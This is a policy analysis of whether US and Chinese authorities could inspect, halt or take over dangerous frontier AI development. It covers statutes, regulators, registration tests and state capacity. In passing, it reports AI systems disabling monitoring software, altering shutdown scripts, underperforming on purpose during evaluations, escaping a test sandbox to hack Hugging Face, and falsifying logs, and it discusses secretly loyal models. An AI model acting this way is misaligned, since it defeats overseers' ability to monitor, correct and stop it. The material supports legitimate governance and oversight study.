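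The statute also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. These summaries partly close the gap in the federal review, which covers models intended for release.

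SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't let anyone order a halt. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties and would be 0.004% of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to the largest developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which was the closest any of these states came to having the power to stop a release.

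Illinois's SB 315 focuses on checking companies' claims and provides for audits from 2028, which may be late if AI systems are doing most AI research by then. Two Californian bills from 2025 would help create a profession of private inspectors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to invite inspections, but if they could choose their inspectors, the inspectors would have a reason to be lenient.

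The Senate draft could eliminate much of this. Whether that would improve control overall depends on the final text. A federal power to block models would do more for control than California's fines, but federal law has no equivalent to the reports the state requires on deceptive models and internal use.

### Private inspectors

Private organisations already have more access to the strongest models than most officials do. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had outside groups, its own staff and two governments spend thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators work inside the company. They can watch a model develop over months instead of testing a finished product for a few weeks,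 and this kind of access is the most likely to catch a system that behaves well only in formal tests.

Auditors don't have to be better engineers than the people they audit to check whether a company did what it promised, but they do need reliable records. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful and it becomes harder to understand why they produce the outputs they do.

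Insurers could ask for evidence of safety before covering a developer, and charge careless developers more. This works best for accidents of a familiar size. An insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy, so it has little reason to charge more when the worst outcome is the end of human control rather than a very expensive accident.

Journalists can report without anyone's permission, and they have revealed some of the government's own oversight. Reporters at Bloomberg News saw a letter in which Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) published extracts. But journalists depend on leaks, and they can't test a model that is still in the laboratory.

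All the others depend on the developer for access. The developer can choose which version of a model evaluators see, how long they have and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Government testers partly share this problem. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised them earlier access, help from its own engineers and a large allocation of compute. These are useful, but Anthropic could withdraw them. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A law guaranteeing access would help both private and government testers.

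### If a training run looked dangerous this week

Suppose that in December 2026, engineers at an American developer notice that a half-trained model has been disabling the software that monitors it. The chief executive could stop the training run within minutes, without anyone's permission. The board could order the chief executive to stop it, or appoint a new one. An embedded evaluator could urge them to stop the run, and could go public if the contract allowed it.

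If the executives carried on, the Commerce Department could send another letter the same day, barring the company's foreign engineers from the model. At a laboratory that relied heavily on them, this might end the run, or it might leave a smaller American team in charge of a system it understood less well. The Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department could ask a judge for an injunction, but they would have to show that the company was breaking a law, which would be much easier if the model had already attacked somebody. The president might claim emergency powers, though their extent is uncertain.

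All of these officials would first have to hear about the problem. CAISI could ask to see the model, but the company could refuse. Under SB 53, the developer would have to tell California about the deception if it materially increased catastrophic risk, but it might have 15 days to do so. Its own staff would first judge how serious the incident was. New York's reporting duty does not begin until January.

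If the United States built a superintelligence first, timely action would depend mainly on a few executives, who would have the most to lose commercially by stopping. The government would have its best chance of intervening early if a developer asked for help.

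## Who in China could inspect or stop a dangerous system?

Chinese regulators can keep a new chatbot from the public until they have examined it, which no American agency has a general power to do. But they mostly examine the chatbot's answers, and they have much less legal authority over a model that is still in training or that its developer uses only in-house. The leaders of the Communist Party, who rank above the regulators, can order a company to stop even if no law authorizes it.

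This table compares the main Chinese bodies on the same four points as the American ones.

| Body | Sees models before release? | Can demand information? | Can order a halt? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | yes, if the developer plans a public service in mainland China | yes, about training data and algorithms | of a public service | doubles as the office of a Party commission |
| CAICT | if the developer enrols | no | no | belongs to the industry ministry |
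| TC260 | no | no | no | works under the CAC, with developers' help |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | its own, and others' if they agree | no known right | of its own models only | state-backed, and competes with the companies it would test |
| CnAISDA and university institutes | if the developer agrees | no | no | mostly made up of state institutions |
| Party leadership | if it asks | yes, in practice | yes, in practice | answers to nobody |

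### How a chatbot gets registered

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such a service to the public in mainland China. A company with a new chatbot generally goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the service, or hires an assessor to do it, and writes a report on the results.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with details of its training data, the rules its data labellers followed, the keywords it blocks and its test questions.
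3. Provincial officials check the documents and put questions of their own to the chatbot.
4. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it.

The company must then keep policing content, protecting users and labelling what the AI generates. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that regulators can also inspect a public service's training data, how that data was labelled, and the service's algorithms. If a company breaks the rules and won't fix the problem, regulators can suspend the service.

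TC260 detailed the test in a 2024 technical document. Of the 31 risks that developers must guard against, eight are violations of "core socialist values" and nine are forms of discrimination. The others are commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights (such as privacy), and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is about a model that deceives its developer or resists being switched off.

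Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

A 90% pass mark may be good enough for a test of content, because a company can block a bad answer once somebody has seen it. But it would be far too low for a test of control, because nobody could safely run a superintelligence that tried to escape in one test out of ten.

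Registration could still become useful for control. Chinese developers are used to showing their models to the state and waiting for permission, and the CAC has officials across the country who handle applications. The CAC could add tests for deception or sabotage to this existing procedure, while the US government would first need a law to make such tests compulsory. The officials would need new skills, though, because most of their experience is with content.

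### What the rules leave out

The rules cover services, so a developer that trains a model and uses it only for its own research doesn't have to register it. Concordia AI describes an article in *Science* in which Chinese legal experts present this research exemption as good for innovation. The experts, who include the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, also want "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

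The exemption would matter a great deal if a developer kept a superintelligence in-house. The American federal review has the same gap. California's reporting duties partly close it, but the Chinese rules contain no clear equivalent to those duties.

Open-weight models are another gap. According to Zhao, a company that only publishes a model's weights may not be providing a service to the public. The CAC may therefore have firm authority over a chatbot but very little over the release of the model behind it. But most large developers also run public chatbots that they want to keep online, so they have good reason to listen when the CAC objects to something else they are doing. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a draft export-control rule would restrict the transfer of some models abroad, and that the Commerce Ministry says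 the rule would help keep AI under human control.

Neither China nor the United States gives outsiders a legal right to watch a model during training. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, but those promises are voluntary. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese officials have not proposed a similar arrangement. They rely instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing.

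China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. The article commits the government to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI points out that it is in a chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers.

TC260's guidelines for responding to AI incidents, published a month earlier, are more practical. They recommend that companies set up a response team, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. When an incident occurs, the company should grade it on a four-level scale, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if it is significant. A mass leak of sensitive personal data, for example, falls in the second most serious level.

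The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. If a model deceived its testers without leaking data or producing illegal content, the deception would not clearly fit any of these categories, so the developer might not treat it as an incident. Still, a company that had practised suspending a chatbot after a data leak would probably be quicker to suspend a system doing something worse.

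### The framework, from forecast to incident report

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with loss of control much more directly than the binding rules do. The first version, from September 2024, treated it as a distant possibility in which future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0, a year later, added that loss of control could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing it a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer note that Version 2.0 also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

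TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites industry reports of a model that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue its task. In other reports, models deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The preface states that AI is already beginning to improve itself, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of its progress will escape human prediction and control.

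The framework still calls innovation the "first priority", and its idea of safety remains very broad. The same chapter lists both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. An official who had to reduce the risks in that chapter could work entirely on chip supply without addressing deception.

The framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. According to Zhao, it calls for developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access. But Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials would. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within about a year. If the new material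 on loss of control became binding as quickly, developers could face requirements by the autumn of 2027. It will probably take longer, because researchers don't yet agree on how to test for hidden intentions, which is harder than checking for a label.

Companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write version 2.0. Their engineers know things that officials don't, but the companies have an interest in standards their own models can meet.

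### New rules in preparation

Rules on AI agents are the most developed. In May 2026 the CAC, the country's economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard, developers must get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Controlling a superintelligence would require similar abilities, but a duty to improve is hard to enforce unless someone specifies the standard developers must meet.

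A mandatory national standard for agent safety could give China a way to inspect or stop a dangerous system. China has begun drafting one, which Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first in the world. Its drafters can draw on a 90-page TC260 report on agents, which sets out 11 threats and measures against them. Most of the threats are everyday problems such as data leaks, but the measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

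China has been slower to produce a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, and scholars had published a first proposal by that August, as DigiChina recorded. In October 2026, Concordia AI was again covering draft laws written by experts. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the economic planning agency said officials were speeding up legislation to supervise AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that companies would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but would get a transition period and room to experiment. By early December, officials did not appear to have published a draft or a date.

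If the law covers development, it could fill the largest gap in the current rules. The announcement doesn't make clear whether regulators could stop a training run or would only receive paperwork about it.

Officials can be specific when they know what they want. On December 2 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). That standard is also only a proposal, but nobody has yet written anything as concrete for switching off a frontier model. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks a major security incident could change how Beijing handles open-weight releases. Such an incident might also speed up the other rules.

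### A network instead of an institute

China has no single counterpart to CAISI or UK AISI. CnAISDA, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, though foreign observers had hoped it might become such a counterpart. Geopolitechs expected China's new world AI organisation to replace it as the main body for safety diplomacy. That organisation, founded in July 2026 with 29 member countries, mostly offers training and technical help to developing countries, so it is unlikely to inspect Chinese laboratories.

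Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, says Chinese leaders often govern an important technology through several overlapping bodies that combine research, industrial policy and standards, as they have with semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. He sees the same pattern developing in AI safety, with a growing division of labour, and thinks foreigners who ask where China's AI safety institute is may be asking the wrong question.

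Shanghai AI Laboratory builds many of the technical tools for inspecting AI systems. Because it trains large models, its engineers understand things that are hard to learn by questioning a finished chatbot, such as how a model changes from one saved version to the next. Researchers in Beijing work more on which risks to test for. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance develops evaluation standards and ways to judge how mature a developer's safety practices are. Zeng Yi's institute studies catastrophic risks and autonomous agents, and has built a test called ForesightSafety Bench.

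The main weakness of this arrangement, as Triolo points out, is that Shanghai AI Laboratory may have to evaluate its competitors' models. It is a developer and a commercial operation as well as a state-supported research institute. Triolo finds little public evidence that it has a legal right to see unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. A company might reasonably hesitate to show its best work to a competitor, even a state-supported one.

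His account explains why China has a network, but the network may not be good at catching a dangerous system. Suppose each of three institutes has a 40% chance of noticing a hidden fault. If all three examine the model and their chances are independent, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will notice the fault. If the developer turns all three away, none will. CAISI needs developers' consent too, but everyone knows that testing frontier models is its job. In the Chinese network, each institute could assume that another had checked.

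CAICT has the most routine contact with companies of any member, through its summer tests and certificates. A certificate may help a company win customers, but nothing suggests that a company needs one to launch a model. Chinese authorities also began building a state-led safety benchmark in July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns it is meant to address. This, along with CAICT's ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, suggests that state testers would look for more familiar faults first.

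### The Party above the regulators

The CAC is a government regulator and also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its officials can therefore enforce the Interim Measures and also pass on Xi's wishes. Xi also chairs the Party's commission on national security, and another Party commission oversees science and technology. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of top leaders, ranks above all these bodies.

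These bodies don't need a statute that mentions training runs to stop one. If the Cyberspace Affairs Commission ordered a developer to stop, the developer's executives probably wouldn't question the order's legal basis. Large Chinese companies have internal Party committees, and the state now owns part of DeepSeek, according to Graylin. Chinese courts also answer to the Party, so a company couldn't delay an order from the leadership by suing, as an American developer might.

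To stop a dangerous system, China's leaders would have to believe that the danger was real. Xi's speech in July contained his first known reference to loss of control in AI, though he had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. One safety researcher joked at the Shanghai conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Analysts at DigiChina were less sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as researchers do, but saw a possible hint of that worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Framework 3.0 uses the same two categories, and counts models that deceive their evaluators among the inherent risks. But it also counts hallucinations and poor training data among them, so Xi may have meant ordinary problems like these.

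No Chinese institution can act against the leadership's wishes. An American president who wanted to keep a dangerous project going would at least have to deal with Congress, the courts and the states. In China, a scientist at Tsinghua or an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China could try to persuade the leaders, but would have no other authority to appeal to if that failed.

### If a training run looked dangerous this week

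If engineers at a Chinese developer discovered that a half-trained model had been disabling its monitoring software, as in the earlier American example, their chief executive could also stop the training run within minutes.

If the executives carried on, the regulators' formal powers would not fit the problem well. The CAC could ask about training data and algorithms if they were connected with a public service. It could refuse to register a new chatbot based on the model, and might find grounds to suspend an existing one, but neither step would stop the training. The company could report the problem under TC260's incident guidelines, or decide that they didn't apply. Shanghai AI Laboratory could offer to examine the model, but the company could decline. The police would have a stronger case if the model had already broken into someone else's computers.

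The Party could ignore these limits. A senior official could call the company and tell it to stop the run, preserve the evidence and let in engineers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory would then have access it has no legal right to, possibly the same day. This is the main advantage of the Chinese arrangement, because an American president might first need lawyers to find a statute that allowed the same steps.

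Chinese officials might not learn that a system is dangerous. No Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to report that a model in training has deceived it, and the institutes most likely to recognise the danger have no right to be present during training. If China's top leaders did find out, they could stop the training run without anyone's consent. They could also tell the company to continue, and no one in China would have the authority to overrule them.

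## Could either government carry out a halt or take over development?

Xi Jinping could order a Chinese developer to stop a training run immediately, while legal questions might delay an American president by a day. In both countries, other people would then have to find the right data centres and every copy of the model, switch them off, and make sure nobody restarted them. Taking over development would be harder still, because officials would have to run the system as well as stop it.

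### Two kinds of state power

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, has at least two parts, which the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) calls despotic and infrastructural power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and put decisions into effect throughout the country. A Roman emperor could order almost anything, but he had trouble enforcing it far from Rome. A modern tax office has infrastructural power because it knows what nearly everyone earns, even though the orders it can give are limited.

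| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | feudal (medieval Europe) | bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | imperial (ancient Rome) | authoritarian (the Soviet Union) |

In Mann's scheme, the United States is a bureaucratic state and China an authoritarian one. Mann suspected that authoritarian states give up some infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions throughout society, in exchange for command. Neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its people as fully in the Second World War as Britain did. China may therefore lack some of what it needs for a halt. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) applies his ideas to the United States and finds that infrastructural power is reciprocal. If a government relies on AI companies to carry out its decisions, the companies gain bargaining power over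 it.

Officials would also need technical expertise. They could cut the power to a building with very little of it, but confirming that no copy of the model has left the building, or running a half-trained system safely, takes people who have trained such systems. The Chinese state employs some of these people at Shanghai AI Laboratory, while most of their American counterparts work for the companies that the government would be trying to stop. The Super Intelligence Force includes the vice president and the defence secretary (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*) and would have to borrow its engineers.

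### What China has stopped

In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Over the following year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. Alibaba accepted its fine at once. An order to halt AI development would go to some of the same companies, whose executives remember these actions.

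But regulators would find it much harder to check whether a model was still running on a company's own servers than whether Didi was still in the app stores. The tutoring ban may be a better guide, since many parents evaded it by paying for secret lessons.

Bitcoin mining is an even closer parallel to AI development, because both use warehouses full of computers. China had the largest share of the world's mining when its central government cracked down in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks the industry, recorded no Chinese activity in July or August, and then more than a fifth of the world total in September. Some miners had probably been hiding their location. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, because it needs thousands of advanced chips working together. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a hidden copy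 could escape inspectors, as some miners seem to have done.

The COVID-19 lockdowns were a much larger operation. On January 23, 2020, the government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, for 76 days. In the spring of 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents for about two months. Neighbourhood committees and phone apps that gave each person a health code made this possible, so the lockdowns took infrastructural power as well as a despotic order. The same power could surely keep engineers out of a data centre. A halt could still be harder to enforce than a lockdown, because AI development is harder to see than people on a street, and a superintelligence might try to persuade people to let it keep running.

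China's government kept its zero-COVID policy for too long and then dropped it too fast. By late 2022 the virus was spreading too easily to contain and people were protesting in several cities, yet most people over 80 had not received a booster shot. On December 7 officials lifted most of the restrictions. They counted about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, while outside estimates of the total run to more than a million. A halt in AI development could end the same way if a government stopped a system for a year, failed to use the year to repair it, and let the developer restart everything when the halt became too hard to sustain.

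Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego, discussed the reasons for such mistakes with Patel in *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. He thinks China's leaders get plenty of expert advice but reject policies that would reduce the Party's power, such as letting scientists become more independent. Giving a team of engineers the authority to decide when a superintelligence was safe to restart would also reduce the Party's power.

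Beijing also depends on local governments, which do about 85% of China's public spending by Patel's figures. Graylin and colleagues write that these governments attract AI companies with offices, computing resources and access to senior officials, and that many want shares in start-ups. Local leaders' careers depend on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. If a city's best-known company stopped work, the mayor would do badly on most of these measures, and might not search thoroughly for servers that were still running.

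Beijing can press local officials to enforce a halt. Since 1994 the central government has collected the most lucrative taxes and returned money to the provinces with conditions attached. Shih says the collapse of the land market has left local governments highly dependent on these payments, and that Xi purges even Politburo members who are slow to carry out his orders. Local officials would probably enforce a halt that Xi plainly cared about, but they would be less reliable if he turned to other things.

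Some of the computers that Chinese developers use are outside China. Graylin reports that these developers still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which they access through partners abroad. Chinese police can't enter a data centre in Southeast Asia, so to halt a training run there, the developer's staff would have to shut it down remotely or Beijing would have to ask a foreign government for help.

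### What the United States has built and stopped

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, is the usual evidence that the US government can take charge of a dangerous technology. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Officials recruited many of the best physicists, and companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission control of nuclear materials and the plants that made them, which came close to nationalising a whole field of technology.

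When the Manhattan Project began, hardly any private nuclear industry existed to object. AI developers, by contrast, already own the models and employ the experts, so a president who took over OpenAI would depend on staff who could resign. The Manhattan Project is also poor evidence that such an effort can stop. Many of its scientists had joined for fear of a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat had left months earlier, on learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

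Operation Warp Speed shows how quickly the US government can bring in outside expertise. It began in May 2020 under a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline and an army general, and paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, but officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year and reached fewer than 3 million. The government could bring outside engineers into an AI laboratory in the same way, but the developer would have less reason to cooperate than the vaccine companies had, because a halt would cost it money.

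A better precedent for a halt is the Federal Aviation Administration's order on September 11, 2001, for all civilian aircraft over the United States to land. About 4,500 did so within a few hours. Controllers could see most of the planes on radar and talk to the pilots, who had every reason to obey. Nobody in Washington has a comparable picture of which training runs are under way, and a developer that believed it was about to win a race might not want to stop.

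Emergency powers might let a president act quickly but not for long. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills for the government. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize them. If the government held an AI company for two months, it might have time to test a suspect model, but probably not to build a safe replacement. It would also rely during that time on the managers it had just overruled.

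### Could Washington compel a developer?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that some of its powers are much better established than others. The government regularly uses the Act to make companies fill its orders first. It can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities, but it has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, but Trump later revoked that order.

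None of these powers was designed to stop a training run. A president might be able to stop one by allocating a data centre's chips to defence work, but judges have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2026, so any order after that date would depend on Congress renewing it.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to let the military use Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that if Anthropic refused, the government might use the Act to take the software anyway or declare the company a supply-chain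 risk. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August a judge in California set aside one version of the label because its statute requires an adversary bent on sabotage or subversion. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the label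 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

In seven months, the government drove Anthropic out of military work but did not get the product it had demanded. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and its reported value rose to more than $900 billion. The pressure may have worked better on its competitors, several of which had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change how companies behaved.

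Hegseth wanted a company to supply something, whereas a halt would only require a developer to stop. Officials can check that a cluster of chips is idle more easily than they can check what a retrained model will do. Rozenshtein thinks forced retraining would be especially hard to defend in court, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech. A halt would avoid some of these problems, but the developer would have more reason to fight it because its whole business would be at risk.

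The dispute is also worrying because the government was using its power to remove a developer's restrictions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that officials could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced terms they disliked. That might include a developer that restrained its system for fear of losing control of it.

### One project or several?

Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. Such a project could make control easier. Companies race one another as well as China, and merging them would remove the first of these reasons to skip tests. The government would also have fewer buildings to guard and only one organisation to stop. Suppose five companies are close to superintelligence, and each has an 80% chance of stopping when it hears of a dangerous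 fault. If they decide independently, all five will stop only about 33% of the time, while a single project with the same chance of stopping would do so 80% of the time.

Five separate companies, however, are more likely to find a fault than one merged project. If each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw that all their systems share, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will notice it. A merged project would have more staff than any of the five, but they would probably use the same methods and answer to the same boss. Outside researchers, from Amazon, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a secret national project would have no outsiders to do this. Any mistake in its training methods would also affect the country's only frontier system.

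A government could have both advantages if several companies checked one another's work and it had the power to stop them all. The United States has competing companies, but its government has no clear power to stop them. China's government has that power but gives outsiders less opportunity to find and publish faults.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued against merging Western AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. The government could protect it better, but spies would try harder to get in, as they did at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project. Forethought's researchers could not tell whether these effects would be good or bad overall. They were more confident that a single project would give too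 much power to too few people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain that danger in another Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that replaced them would remove this obstacle. A coup becomes easier if one small group has sole access to the best systems, if the systems are openly loyal to a leader, or if somebody has secretly trained them to serve him. Katzke and Futerman fear that even a well-controlled American superintelligence could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

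Most of this has little bearing on whether humans keep control, but secret loyalties are an exception. A model that conceals whom it serves is misaligned from the point of view of its official overseers. Whoever planted the loyalty would want to weaken any test that might expose it, and those tests might also be the only way to catch a model with its own goals.

For now, neither country has a single project. The US government has at least five developers to deal with, although the Trump administration has reportedly discussed buying shares in OpenAI and other laboratories (The Wire China, *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, 2026). China's field is narrowing. Graylin and colleagues observed that companies showed more than 100 models at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. They also found that companies with plans to expand abroad often resist state investment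 because foreign customers and governments distrust it.

In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, only the state's AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, 2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself and kept control of the company (Jiang, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan more in October (The Business Times, *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*), and the investors included powerful state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

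These votes probably add little to the state's power to stop DeepSeek, since the Party can give Liang orders without owning any shares, but they might help officials find out what the company is doing. Beijing could merge DeepSeek with its rivals much faster than Washington could merge OpenAI with Anthropic. But Shih thinks the Party fears that somebody, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to take power from it. That fear might stop its leaders from putting every model in one place, or make them insist on running that place themselves.

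### The price of a single decision

Concentrated authority speeds up an incorrect order to continue as much as a correct order to stop. Suppose the leader's decision is final in one country. In another, courts, companies and legislators block half of all correct orders to stop but overturn 40% of incorrect orders to continue. If the leaders of both countries choose correctly 70% of the time, the first country stops the system in 70% of cases and the second in 47%. If the leaders are right only 20% of the time, the figures are 20% and 42%. With these invented numbers, the first country does better when the leaders are right more than about 44% of the time.

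China would be better placed to halt development within its own borders, because its government has broader powers, more experience of stopping whole industries, and courts that would not interfere. It is harder to judge which government could better take over development. Beijing could seize a laboratory more easily, but either government would need the engineers' help, and frightened engineers would not be much use for finding faults.

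How much China's advantage would help depends on how well Xi would choose. He leads many of the small groups that make policy, and nearly everyone else in them ranks below him. Shih doubts that any of them would dare to argue with him.

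## Would warnings reach the people able to act?

The United States would be more likely than China to get a warning to leaders who could stop a dangerous system. If an American company misses a problem or keeps it quiet, victims, reporters and former employees can still make it public, while the authorities in China can block most of these routes. American warnings can still come late. In 2026 American developers learned of their own agents' break-ins days or months afterward, and in the best-documented case the victim announced the attack before the developer knew its agent was responsible.

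A warning usually passes through several people. An engineer or a monitoring program notices something, managers accept that it is serious, the company tells the government, and officials tell someone who can order a halt. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the warning reaches that person in only 41% of cases. If there is also an independent 30% chance that the news reaches them another way, such as through a leak, the figure rises to 59%. Without that second route, each step would have to succeed about 88% of the time to reach 59%.

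### How fast the American warnings travelled

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them. Between July 11 and 13 the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a report that VOA attributes to Reuters.

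Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended. The agents had left plenty of evidence, but OpenAI did not connect it with the attack in time to stop them. A superintelligence with a week's head start might have copied itself to places where nobody would look.

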